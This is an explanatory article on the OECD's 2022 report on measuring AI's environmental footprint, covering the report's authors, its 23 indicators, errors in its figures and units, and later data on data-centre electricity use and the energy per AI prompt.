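# The OECD's 2022 report on measuring the environmental impacts of AI compute and applications

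## What is the OECD's 2022 report on AI's environmental footprint, and who wrote it?

In November 2022 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications*, a 56-page survey of current and possible ways to measure AI's electricity use, carbon emissions, water use and waste. The report collects existing figures and indicators, sorts them by stage in the life of the hardware, and lists five gaps in standards and data. It contains few new measurements.

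The OECD is a forum of 38 member countries that supplies governments with statistics, policy analysis and standards. Digital Economy Papers like this one are meant to inform governments and are not binding, unlike the OECD's formal Decisions, which are legally binding according to its *How we work* page. The series includes policy reports, which an OECD committee must declassify, and occasional working papers that share early findings. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy approved and declassified the AI footprint paper on 28 September 2022. The paper's other parent body was the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance.

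### Why the OECD took up the question

OpenAI estimated in 2018, in a figure the OECD cites, that the computation needed to train leading AI systems had grown by hundreds of thousands of times since 2012. Yet the electricity use of the world's data centres had hardly changed. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put it at 194 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 200 to 250 in 2020, about 1% of world electricity demand in both years. By another estimate, demand for computing in data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by 6%.

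Better hardware and a shift to very large data centres explain most of that flat trend, and AI was probably still a small part of the load. Efficiency gains might not keep offsetting the growth, because other researchers had found that AI's demand for computation was rising faster than hardware performance.

A flat total for data centre electricity use doesn't show whether AI's share is growing. If AI accounted for a twentieth of the total, its use could double and raise the total by only 5%, well within the 50 terawatt-hour range of the IEA's estimate for 2020. Detecting that growth requires measuring AI separately, and governments had no such figures. Only a few, including Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands, had started to publish electricity data even for data centres as a whole.

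### A group that began by counting computers

The experts behind the paper originally focused on how much AI computing power each country has. In October 2020 the OECD's *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020), a one-page concept note, proposed a task force to measure this. The note mentions neither energy nor climate. A longer outline, Strier's *OECD AI Compute Taskforce* (2021), listed three questions that a government should be able to answer: how much AI compute the country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough for the country's plans. Keith Strier, a vice president at the chip company NVIDIA, chaired the task force.

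Governments were already spending money without those answers. Karine Perset, who ran the OECD's AI policy work, told VentureBeat that some were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments" (*Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs of national governments*). Jack Clark, formerly policy director at OpenAI, compared the situation to making energy policy when nobody measured electricity or oil.

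The group began meeting online in April 2021, every three or four weeks. One of its main concerns was the "compute divide", the gap in access to AI computing power between companies and universities, and between advanced and emerging economies. The group added the environment to its work later. Invitations to its survey in March 2022 still used the name "Task Force on AI Compute", but by that September the OECD was calling it the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate (the Expert Group, from here on).

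Strier co-chaired it in 2022 with Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Jennifer Tyldesley of the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Sana Khareghani, former head of the UK Office for AI, and Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN supercomputing centre, were co-chairs until early that year.

The group's membership list for September 2022 has 55 names: 25 from national delegations, 14 from business, eight from universities and civil society, and eight who were OECD staff or a consultant. The group included people from NVIDIA, Intel, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, all of which sell AI compute. None of the national delegates came from an environment ministry, and most worked on digital policy, industry, telecommunications or research.

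Companies with a commercial interest in the answer helped to frame the question. They shared little of their data, although access to data is the usual defence of such an arrangement. The OECD says its analysis relies largely on public figures and peer-reviewed papers. One large cloud provider did share an estimate of how much its business customers spend on AI computing, on condition of anonymity. The industry members seem to have contributed technical knowledge, especially for the definition of AI compute.

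### The part played by Project RAISE

The environmental expertise came largely from outside the group, much of it from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an initiative that had 25 members in 2022 and was then separate from the OECD. GPAI's working group on responsible AI ran a project called RAISE ("Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment"), led by Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University, Nicolas Miailhe of the think tank The Future Society and Lee Tiedrich of Duke University.

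GPAI's advice to governments before the 2021 climate summit already included collecting data on AI's effect on emissions and setting up standard ways to measure and report it. The OECD's *A responsible AI strategy for climate action* (2021) summarises that advice. The following year RAISE began to act on it, and the paper with the OECD was one of the results.

The OECD published the paper and is formally responsible for it. It credits the GPAI experts with consultation, while GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) calls the paper a "joint report". Celine Caira of the OECD and Johannes Leon Kirnberger, a consultant on AI and climate, did most of the drafting, with input from Perset. The slides of GPAI's *Project RAISE* (2022) list Kirnberger as a project manager for both the OECD and CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supports GPAI's work. Clark belonged to GPAI's working group,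 and Caira and Perset attended it as observers. Given this overlap, "joint" seems a fair description of how the work was done.

### How they gathered the evidence

Caira and Kirnberger drew mainly on a literature review, along with interviews with more than 25 experts and a public survey. The interviewees included people from outside the Expert Group, such as George Kamiya, an energy analyst at the IEA, Dirk Messner of the German Environment Agency, and Emma Strubell and Sasha Luccioni, researchers known for estimating the energy use and emissions of AI models. They also included David Patterson of Google, which had no seat in the Expert Group. Patterson had published on the carbon footprint of Google's machine learning.

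The survey ran in March and April 2022 and drew 118 full or partial responses from volunteers. About 36% of respondents worked in the private sector, 30% in academia and 20% in government. In *Action*, a message to the mailing lists of the AI benchmarking group MLCommons, Kanter (2022) asked readers to fill in the form and share it on LinkedIn and Twitter. Kanter described the environmental questions as an optional section for those with relevant expertise. Because of this kind of recruitment, the response rate can't be calculated and the answers can't be taken to represent the whole industry. The OECD labelled the results "preliminary" and put them in an annex. The paper's figures for energy, carbon and water aren't based on them.

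The OECD is open about five limitations:

- Standardised, validated data on AI's environmental impacts are scarce. This is worst for water and for the full life of the equipment.
- A handful of hardware, software and cloud companies dominate the market, and some of them treat detailed figures as trade secrets.
- The available data did not allow the drafters to separate types of AI, such as machine learning and the older "symbolic" systems that follow hand-written rules.
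- The paper does not go far into the computing that goes into cleaning and preparing data before a model learns from it.
- It also leaves largely aside "edge" devices, meaning phones, cameras, cars and other connected equipment that run AI outside a data centre.

The last of these could be a big omission. Strier's 2021 outline cited a prediction that 80% of the world's AI compute would move to the edge within a few years, but proposed starting with data centres because counting trillions of devices was impractical. If that prediction is right, the paper leaves out most of its subject. The scarcity of data matters more for the figures that the paper does contain. Where there were no figures for AI, the paper often had to use figures for data centres or for information technology in general, and a reader who mistakes those for AI's own footprint will overstate it.

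Caira and Kirnberger presented the finished paper on 15 November 2022 at COP27, the United Nations climate conference in Egypt. The OECD announced a panel that included Strier, Tiedrich, Kamiya and Costa Rica's deputy energy minister. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, so the paper predates the mass use of chatbots.

### The basic terms

The Expert Group found no standard definition of AI compute and spent much of its first year writing one. It defined AI compute as one or more "stacks", or layers, of hardware and software that run specialised AI workloads efficiently. For example, when a phone app sends a voice message to a data centre and gets back a transcript, the AI compute is the data centre's processors, memory, storage and network links that work together to produce the transcript, along with the software that coordinates them.

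The word "efficiently" matters in that definition because an ordinary office computer can also run a small AI model, only slowly. The OECD sets no threshold for how efficient a machine must be to count. The same processors can also train a language model one day and simulate the weather the next, which is partly why AI's share of computing is so hard to isolate.

AI compute is used for training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. An email spam filter, for example, is trained on many messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk. Inference happens each time the filter sorts a new message. A developer may train a model once and then run it billions of times, so a figure for training alone can leave out a large part of the energy used.

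For the hardware itself the Expert Group uses a lifecycle of four stages: production, transport, operations and end-of-life. A refrigerator goes through the same four. A factory makes it from mined metals, a lorry delivers it, it draws current in a kitchen for years, and at last someone recycles it or dumps it. Training and inference both belong to operations, the stage for which the drafters found by far the most data. (The OECD also has an "AI system lifecycle", which runs from planning and design to monitoring. That one describes the development of the software and has nothing to do with mines or scrapyards.)

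AI's direct impacts are its effects on the environment across those four stages. Its indirect impacts come from how people use it. For a navigation app, the electricity its servers use is a direct impact, while the fuel drivers save by avoiding a traffic jam is a beneficial indirect impact. If easier journeys then lead people to drive more, the extra fuel they use is also an indirect impact and may cancel the saving. Economists call this a rebound effect.

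Caira and Kirnberger took the distinction between direct and indirect effects from a 2001 report on information technology in general, which Frans Berkhout and Julia Hertin of the University of Sussex wrote for the OECD. Berkhout and Hertin used three categories. First-order effects come from making, running and discarding the equipment. Second-order effects come from changes in how the economy makes and distributes things, as when a video call replaces a flight. Third-order effects work through growth, consumption and ways of life. The 2022 paper combines the second and third categories as "indirect" effects.

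That scheme is simpler, but it groups very different effects together. An engineer can at least try to calculate the fuel that a route planner saves, but it is much harder to say how far any one technology has changed where people live. Hertin and Berkhout (2002) gave the example of some American teleworkers who cut their commuting, then lost part of the saving by moving further from the office or making more short trips from home. Berkhout and Hertin concluded in *De-materialising and re-materialising* (2004) that such effects are hard to trace because information technology reaches into nearly all economic activity.

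In the 2002 article, they also argued that the direct effects of information technology were small compared with the indirect and structural ones. They were writing about PCs and online shopping, and the balance may be different for AI. The OECD's paper cannot show whether it is, because nearly all the indicators it lists are for direct impacts, where measurements already existed.

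## What does the report propose to measure, and how do its indicators work?

The OECD lists 23 indicators, of which 22 concern direct impacts and one covers all the indirect effects of using AI. It offers them as metrics "to consider" and doesn't rank them, set targets or ask anyone in particular to report them. In the table, CO2e stands for carbon dioxide equivalent, a common unit for all greenhouse gases.

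| Stage | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Production (4) | Greenhouse gas emissions, in tonnes of CO2e; carbon intensity, in tonnes of CO2e per person or per dollar of revenue; share of renewable energy; share of recycled or renewable materials |
| Transport (3) | Greenhouse gas emissions; carbon intensity; share of low-carbon or renewable energy |
| Operations: energy (3) | Electricity consumption and renewable electricity consumption, both in terawatt-hours; power usage effectiveness (PUE) |
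| Operations: emissions (3) | Greenhouse gas emissions; carbon intensity; carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) |
| Operations: water (5) | Withdrawal, consumption and discharge, all in cubic metres; water usage effectiveness (WUE), in litres per kilowatt-hour; withdrawal per person or per dollar of revenue |
| End-of-life (4) | Electronic waste, in tonnes; recycling rate; electronics disposal efficiency; share of electronic waste that goes to landfill |
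| Indirect impacts (1) | Net environmental cost or benefit of using an AI application |

Most of these indicators are general measures for data centres or electronics. The report identifies AI-specific measures only for operations, chiefly for energy and emissions, and even the operations indicators in the table don't separate AI from other computing. PUE, for example, is calculated for a whole data centre, regardless of what its computers are running.

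The AI-specific measures appear in the text around the lists, which mentions several tools for estimating the footprint of a single model. Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye (2020), in *Green Algorithms*, set out the arithmetic behind one of them:

- energy = running time × (processor power × processor usage + memory power) × PUE
- emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

They applied it to BERT, a Google language model that took 79 hours to train on 64 graphics processors at about 63% usage. With world-average values for PUE (1.67) and for electricity (475 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour), one training run emits about 754 kilograms of CO2e. Developers usually train a model more than once to find good settings, and 100 runs would emit about 75 tonnes.

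"Carbon intensity" in this formula means emissions per kilowatt-hour. In the OECD's lists it means emissions per person or per dollar of revenue, which is a much weaker measure. For example, a chipmaker that raises its prices lowers its emissions per dollar without changing how it makes chips.

### PUE, CUE and WUE

Three of the indicators are ratios with the same denominator, the energy that the computing equipment uses:

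- PUE = total energy of the data centre ÷ energy of the computing equipment
- CUE = emissions from the total energy ÷ energy of the computing equipment
- WUE = water use ÷ energy of the computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity entering a data centre reaches the computers. In practice, some goes to cooling, power conversion and lighting.

A hypothetical data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year for its computers and another 15 for overhead. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 115 ÷ 100, or 1.15. If its electricity causes 0.3 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, it emits 34,500 tonnes a year. Dividing those emissions by the computers' electricity use gives a carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) of 0.345 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. If its water usage effectiveness (WUE) is 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour used by the computers, it uses 180 million litres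 of water a year.

Now suppose the operator installs better processors, which do the same work with 80 gigawatt-hours, while the overhead stays the same.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing energy (GWh) | 100 | 80 |
| Overhead (GWh) | 15 | 15 |
| Total energy (GWh) | 115 | 95 |
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| Emissions (tonnes of CO2e) | 34,500 | 28,500 |
| CUE (kg of CO2e per kWh) | 0.345 | 0.356 |

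The data centre emits 6,000 tonnes less, but its PUE and CUE both get worse. The example is slightly unfair, because computers that run cooler also need less cooling. But if the overhead fell in proportion, to 12 gigawatt-hours, PUE would stay at 1.15 and still wouldn't show the improvement. Conversely, if the operator of the original data centre added idle servers that drew another 50 gigawatt-hours, with no extra overhead, PUE would fall to 1.10, which counts as an improvement.

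The OECD warns that focusing on only a few indicators, such as PUE, could have unintended consequences. It says that investment in energy-saving equipment, like the new processors in the table above, also matters. It mentions the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, but none of the OECD's 23 indicators measures how much computing a data centre gets from each kilowatt-hour. Such a measure would have shown the new processors as a 20% saving.

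Power usage effectiveness (PUE) figures from different operators aren't always comparable. Lannelongue and colleagues report that some operators publish a yearly average and others a best case, such as a winter value when the building needs little cooling. Operators also differ on whether to count security systems or on-site power generation. The OECD report is also inconsistent, because it defines PUE in one place as a ratio of power, which is measured at a given moment, and in another as a ratio of energy, which is measured over a period.

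CUE's one clear advantage is that it reflects where the electricity comes from. In the simple case, it equals PUE multiplied by the emissions per kilowatt-hour (1.15 × 0.3 = 0.345). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts planned to move its supercomputing from Reading in England to Bologna in Italy, where the PUE would fall from 1.45 to 1.27 but electricity was about a third more carbon-intensive. Lannelongue and colleagues estimated that emissions from one of its forecasting models would therefore rise from 299 to 350 kilograms a day, unless the new site got cleaner power than the rest of Italy.

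But the result depends on whether the operator counts emissions by the mix on the local grid (the "location-based" method) or by the electricity it has contracted to buy (the "market-based" method). If the invented data centre bought enough wind power over the year to match its consumption, its market-based CUE would fall to almost zero, even if gas plants supplied the local grid on still nights. The OECD is aware that annual matching can hide fossil electricity, but it doesn't say which method CUE should use.

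WUE is similarly ambiguous, because the OECD gives its unit but doesn't say whether it counts water withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a data centre takes from a source, and consumption is the part it doesn't return. If the invented data centre withdrew 225,000 cubic metres and returned 45,000, its WUE would be 2.25 litres per kilowatt-hour by withdrawal and 1.8 by consumption. Power stations also use water, so an operator who replaces evaporative cooling with electric chillers may move some of the water use there. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, found that reported water figures still typically leave out both electricity generation and chip fabrication. WUE also doesn't reflect local scarcity, although the OECD notes that many American data centres depend on scarce supplies in the west of the country.

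### Emissions from making the equipment

PUE, CUE and WUE cover operational emissions, which come from running equipment, but not embodied emissions, which come from making, transporting and disposing of it. The OECD gives three figures for the share that production contributes: about 15%, about 30% and over 80%. These figures measure different things, so they don't show a rising trend.

The 15% figure covers all the world's data centres in 2015 and equals about 20 million tonnes of CO2e. It comes from *The Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Global ICT and E&M Sectors* (2018) by Malmodin and Lundén, who worked at the telecoms companies Ericsson and Telia.

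*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) estimated the footprint of large machine-learning tasks at Meta and found that roughly 30% was embodied and 70% operational, using location-based emissions. The OECD misreads the 30% as the share of Meta's total emissions that came from producing its data centres. The study assigned each task a part of the hardware's embodied emissions according to how much of the hardware's lifetime the task took up. If making a server caused 4,000 kilograms of CO2e and the server lasts four years, a task that occupies it for one month is assigned about 83 kilograms.

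The method is reasonable, but its inputs are rough. Wu and colleagues had no lifecycle assessment for AI servers, so they used Apple's figure for a desktop computer with two graphics cards. They also had to assume that servers last three to five years and are busy 30 to 60% of the time.

The figure of over 80% is a scenario. Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Carbon*, took emissions data from the chipmakers Intel and AMD and recalculated them for different sources of electricity. On the average US grid, running the hardware caused about 60% of the emissions in Intel's case and 45% in AMD's. On solar or wind power, manufacturing accounted for over 80%. They gave no date by which data centres would reach that point. (Gupta and Wu were co-authors on both papers, so the 30% and the 80% aren't fully independent.)

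The invented data centre shows how the share can rise this far. If embodied emissions are 15% of its total, they come to about 6,100 tonnes a year, on top of the 34,500 from operations. If it ran on wind power, at 11 grams per kilowatt-hour, operational emissions would drop to under 1,300 tonnes. The embodied share would then be 83%, although embodied emissions would be unchanged and the total would have fallen by four-fifths. A high embodied share can therefore be a sign of progress, and it means that further cuts have to come mostly from the hardware.

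The OECD's production indicators include renewable energy, but switching to it would remove only part of the emissions from chipmaking. At the chipmaker TSMC, nearly 30% of the emissions from making large silicon wafers came from chemicals and gases, and clean electricity doesn't remove those emissions. Gupta and colleagues calculated that even electricity 64 times cleaner would reduce emissions per wafer by a factor of only about 2.7. The OECD's list also has no production indicator for water, toxic waste or damage from mining, though the report describes all three as effects of production.

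More recent figures for manufacturing fall between the first two estimates. *Sustainability in AI* (2025), an article on the blog of the software firm Scott Logic, cites a cradle-to-grave study that attributes up to 25% of AI's emissions to manufacturing and up to 5% to data centre construction. For now, running the equipment probably causes most of the emissions wherever the electricity is about as clean as average.

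The OECD, citing Gupta and colleagues, puts transport below 5% of an AI system's lifetime emissions, and below 1% in some estimates. In their breakdown of Apple's 2019 emissions, transport and recycling together make up about 5%. This is weak evidence about AI servers because Apple mostly sells phones and laptops, but transport's share would have to be several times larger to make it a major source of emissions.

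### What Scope 3 figures show

Companies usually report emissions in three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from their own fuel and chemicals, Scope 2 covers those from the energy they buy, and Scope 3 covers those from everything else in their value chain. For a data centre operator, the emissions from making servers fall under Scope 3. The OECD reports that Scope 3's share of Meta's emissions rose from 44% in 2017 to 99% in 2020, and its share of Google's rose from 45% in 2016 to over 90% in 2020. The OECD thinks clean energy purchases are the likely reason.

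Google's reported Scope 3 emissions rose fivefold between 2017 and 2018, while its data centres' energy use rose by 30%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the jump to fuller disclosure of hardware manufacturing. Scope 3 also includes sources such as business travel and commuting. At Facebook (now Meta), construction and hardware made up at most 48% of Scope 3 in 2019, so the 99% figure is far too high to serve as an estimate of embodied emissions.

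An emission's scope also depends on which company reports it. Emissions from a chip factory's electricity are Scope 2 for the chipmaker and Scope 3 for the data centre that buys the chips, so adding up the companies' totals would count them twice. A firm that moves its computing from its own server room to a cloud provider also shifts the emissions from Scope 2 to Scope 3, where reporting was often voluntary. The OECD cites David Mytton, a researcher it interviewed, on firms using the cloud to hide emissions in this way.

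### Is a full lifecycle assessment practical?

A lifecycle assessment adds up a product's environmental impacts from mining to disposal. The OECD suggests assessing individual components of AI compute this way, under existing international standards. According to the report, researchers who leave out production say that its share of the impacts is too small to matter and that full assessments are "impractical at scale".

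The first reason gets weaker as electricity gets cleaner. The second applies more narrowly than the OECD's paper suggests. Lannelongue and colleagues were explaining why their free online calculator left out manufacturing and disposal. They wanted any scientist to be able to use it, and a scientist renting a server can't trace the materials in it. A manufacturer, however, has to assess each product only once. Users could then count their share of the published figure, as Wu and colleagues did with Apple's.

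In a 2024 talk, Gupta noted that lifecycle assessments take a lot of money and time. Estimating emissions from a product's cost is cheaper, but the databases used for this describe chips that are several generations old. Gupta proposes modeling emissions from the chip's design instead. Such models need to cover the whole machine. *EcoServe* (2025) shows that the processors, memory and storage around an AI chip contribute disproportionately to embodied emissions.

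I think the reply is more convincing, at least for large manufacturers, but practice has been slow to change. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that lifecycle standards still don't cover training or inference, and Bahi and colleagues found that embodied carbon remains systematically underreported.

### Why indirect impacts get one indicator

The OECD proposes only one indicator for indirect impacts, an assessment that compares the energy, water, carbon and other resources an AI application saves with those it uses. The OECD explains that applications are too varied, and their effects too diffuse, for anything more precise. Most existing assessments were qualitative, and methods specific to AI were rare.

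Even this one indicator is hard to calculate. The resources an application uses can be measured in principle, but the resources it saves depend on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The four resources also can't be added into a single number, so an application that saves carbon but uses more water has no obvious net result.

Rebound effects make the calculation harder still. In the invented data centre, the new processors saved 20 gigawatt-hours. If computing then became cheaper and customers ran a quarter more of it, the computers would use 100 gigawatt-hours again, with no saving. If customers ran even more, the efficiency gain would have increased total consumption, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

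Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern at Meta, where two years of optimisation cut the power needed for AI by 28.5% against the baseline while AI's total electricity demand kept rising. They call this an example of the paradox. It may be, but Meta had other reasons to expand its use of AI, and to tell, one would need to know how much computing it would have done without the savings.

The OECD also mentions harmful effects unrelated to efficiency, such as AI that helps companies find and extract fossil fuels, and online shop recommendations that lead people to buy more. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that research still neglects such cases because it tends to look at either technical efficiency or applications with an environmental purpose.

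For the benefits, the OECD quotes three consultancies:

- Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated that AI could cut emissions by 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes by 2030, or 5 to 10% of the total.
- PwC estimated 2.4 billion tonnes by 2030, or 4%.
- Capgemini estimated 16% by 2025.

The OECD cautions that such estimates use different methods, which the firms often don't disclose. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. BCG's percentages imply total emissions of about 52 billion tonnes, and PwC's imply 60 billion. The OECD doesn't say what Capgemini's 16% is a share of. If it is a share of world emissions, it would be around 8 billion tonnes, about 50% more than BCG's upper figure and for a date five years earlier. All three firms also advise companies on adopting AI, and PwC's global AI leader was a member of the Expert Group.

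Even the 4% reduction that PwC estimates would be at least 20 times the emissions of cloud and very large data centres, which the OECD puts at 0.1 to 0.2% of the global total. If the consultancies are roughly right, AI's direct impacts are small by comparison, but if they are badly wrong or rebound effects are strong, AI could increase emissions overall.

Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental impacts and found that 82% were positive overall. That count doesn't settle whether AI benefits the environment overall, because 58% of the studies looked at particular applications, often ones that engineers had designed to help the environment. Only 11% looked at wider effects such as rebound, and 53% of those were positive.

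### Errors in units and figures

The OECD writes that the information and communication technology industry emitted 700 "metric tons" of CO2 in 2020, or 1.4% of the world total. The figure should be 700 million tonnes, as the invented data centre alone emits almost 50 times the printed amount. The OECD cites the ITU's *Greenhouse gas emissions trajectories for the information and communication technology sector*, a standard from the UN's telecommunications agency that estimated 2020 emissions from a 2015 baseline. Ericsson's *ICT sector carbon footprint 2020* (2025) gives 764 million tonnes of CO2e, also 1.4%.

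One of the report's water indicators is "water discharge (quality) in cubic meters", but cubic metres measure volume. Measuring quality would require something like temperature or the concentration of pollutants. Perhaps "quality" is a mistake for "quantity". Either way, the indicators include no usable measure of whether water leaves a data centre cleaner or dirtier than it arrived.

A box on Google's AI company DeepMind states that cooling accounts for more than 40% of its data centre energy. That would imply a power usage effectiveness (PUE, total energy divided by the energy used by computing equipment) of at least 1.67, but Google's average was about 1.10. At 1.10, all overhead is only 9% of total energy, so the 40% cut in cooling costs that DeepMind reported would save less than 4% of a data centre's energy.

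## Which data did the report find missing, and which exist now?

The OECD ends its survey with five gaps in measurement:

1. There are no common standards. Researchers use terms like "green AI" and "sustainable AI" interchangeably, indicators differ, and reporting is often optional.
2. Governments and companies collect too little data. The OECD wants figures for countries, for companies and for individual AI models.
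3. AI is hard to separate from other computing, because the same equipment does both.
4. Most research looks at energy use and emissions from operations. Production, transport, end-of-life, biodiversity and indirect impacts get much less attention.
5. Transparency and equity across countries are weak. Experts from advanced economies do most of the analysis, while the OECD expects emerging economies to suffer a disproportionate share of the harm.

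The first gap is mainly about rules, and the other four are about missing knowledge. Since 2022, researchers have learned most about total electricity use and least about who bears the burden.

### World electricity use

The OECD described energy demand as flat, but added that the trend "might vary in the future" and cited one forecast of 783 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2030.

That flat period is over. In April 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. World electricity use was 28,600 TWh that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, a fifth more than the forecast the OECD cited.

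| Year | Data centre electricity (TWh) | Share of world total | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 200–250 | about 1% | IEA, cited by the OECD |
| 2025 | 485 | about 1.7% | IEA, April 2026 |
| 2030 | 783 | about 2.6% | Forecast cited by the OECD |
| 2030 | 950 | about 3% | IEA, April 2026 |

The forecast for data centre electricity use in 2030 has been fairly stable. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) projected 945 TWh. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) gives about 1,000 TWh, citing the agency's November 2026 outlook. Both figures come from the IEA, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The IEA also says that growth depends on continued investment, and that shortages of chips and grid connections make much faster growth before 2030 less likely.

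The OECD's own national figures give some reason to doubt that demand was as flat as it thought. It cites 161 TWh for China in 2018, 70 TWh for the United States in 2014 and at least 42 TWh for the European Union in 2018. These add up to at least 273 TWh, but the OECD's figure for the whole world in 2018 is 205 TWh. The OECD noticed the problem with China and said that the Chinese estimates might include bitcoin mining and 5G networks. If they don't, the world total was too low, and part of the apparent doubling since 2020 only corrects that error. The 17% rise in 2025 doesn't depend on the old baseline, though.

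A world average also hides large differences between countries. Data centres used 1.8% of American electricity in 2014, according to the OECD. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* put their use at 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The OECD gave Ireland's share as 11%, with a projection of 23% by 2030. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported 22% for 2024, nearly the level projected for 2030.

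Data centres caused about 0.5% of the world's CO2 emissions in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*. Kitson reports that the IEA expects their emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 while their electricity use doubles. That implies emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by about 15%, far too little to offset the growth in electricity use.

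### AI's share of the total

In 2022 the OECD had two rough estimates of AI's share. One came from Google, where machine learning used less than 15% of the company's energy from 2019 to 2021. (The OECD's executive summary says "about 15%".) This estimate measures energy, which is the relevant quantity, but it covers a single company that used AI unusually heavily, and it ends before ChatGPT's release.

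The other came from the unnamed cloud provider, whose business customers spent 7 to 10% of their computing budgets on AI. The provider split this into 3 to 4.5% for training and 4 to 4.5% for inference, which adds up to 7 to 9% rather than 7 to 10%.

The bigger problem is that this estimate measures spending instead of electricity use. Suppose customers spend 10% of their computing budget on AI. AI's share of the energy is about 5% if a dollar of AI computing uses half as much electricity as a dollar of ordinary computing, and about 18% if it uses twice as much. The estimate also leaves out AI that the provider runs for itself.

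These differences matter a lot for any estimate of AI's emissions. The invented data centre emits 34,500 tonnes of CO2e a year, and the building's meter reads the same whatever AI's share of that is. AI's emissions are 5,175 tonnes if its share is 15% and 13,800 tonnes if it is 40%.

The best current estimate comes from the IEA, which tracks data centres designed for AI separately from the rest. Spencer Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reports that the agency expects these data centres to triple their electricity use to 465 TWh by 2030. That implies they used about 155 TWh in 2025, or 32% of the total for all data centres, and the share would rise to 49% by 2030. For the invented data centre, a 32% share would mean about 11,000 tonnes.

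The same figures show that AI-focused data centres accounted for most of the recent growth in data centres' electricity use. The IEA says that their use rose by 50% in 2025, which implies that they used about 103 TWh in 2024 and added roughly 52 TWh in 2025. All data centres together added about 70 TWh, and other data centres' use grew by about 6%. The OECD could not have done this calculation in 2022, when a flat total could have hidden growth in AI use.

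The estimate still covers buildings rather than AI itself, because ordinary data centres also run AI models and a data centre designed for AI can do other work. An alternative is to count accelerated servers, which have specialised chips such as graphics processors. The IEA expects these servers' electricity use, which it treats as mainly driven by AI, to grow by 30% a year. That is close to the 28% a year implied by growth from 103 TWh in 2024 to 465 TWh in 2030, which gives the estimate a little support.

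But counting only accelerated servers could miss a good deal of AI. In the OECD's data, about 40% of customers' AI spending at the unnamed cloud provider went on machines with ordinary processors. The share is probably lower for the large language models that now dominate, because they need specialised chips, but nobody has published a figure that would confirm this.

The OECD concedes that it can make sense for policy makers and data centre operators to assess all computing together, with AI as one part. This seems right for many decisions. For example, an electricity company planning a new power line has to supply the whole building, whatever its computers are doing. But a government does need to know AI's share if it wants to compare AI's energy use with the energy AI saves, or to ask AI developers in particular to cut emissions.

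### What one prompt uses

The OECD found that researchers were measuring the energy use and carbon emissions of their own models and reporting them in papers. Companies have since published figures for products that millions of people use.

The most detailed is a Google study from August 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, by Elsworth and colleagues. They measured the electricity used by the machines that serve Google's Gemini assistant, and divided it among the prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours:

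| Part of the system | Watt-hours |
| --- | --- |
| AI chips while working | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for peaks | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data centre overhead | 0.02 |

The estimate depends heavily on what is counted. Elsworth and colleagues calculated that counting only active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Their own method leaves out training, the networks outside the data centre and the user's phone or computer.

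They also put the prompt's emissions at 0.03 grams of CO2e and its water consumption at 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. The emissions figure includes a share of the emissions from making the hardware, which the customer tools in the OECD's survey did not include. Energy per median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 over the preceding year.

Shaolei Ren, who studies the water use of data centres at the University of California, Riverside, and the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao criticised the study in The Verge. They objected that its water figure omits the water that power stations use, and that Google gave only market-based emissions, which credit the company for the clean electricity it buys.

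Both choices lower the result considerably. At the world-average carbon intensity that Lannelongue and colleagues used, 475 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cause about 0.11 grams of emissions, nearly four times Google's total. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that power stations used about 4.5 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour that American data centres consumed in 2023. Adding that water would bring the prompt's use to about 1.3 millilitres, five times Google's figure. The amount is still tiny, but a reader comparing two companies could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

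A median is also a poor guide to total energy use, because a few energy-intensive requests can account for most of it. According to the IEA, generating video, "reasoning" at length or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. Suppose 99 prompts out of 100 use 0.24 watt-hours each and the last uses a thousand times as much. The median is still 0.24 watt-hours, but the average is 2.6, about eleven times as high.

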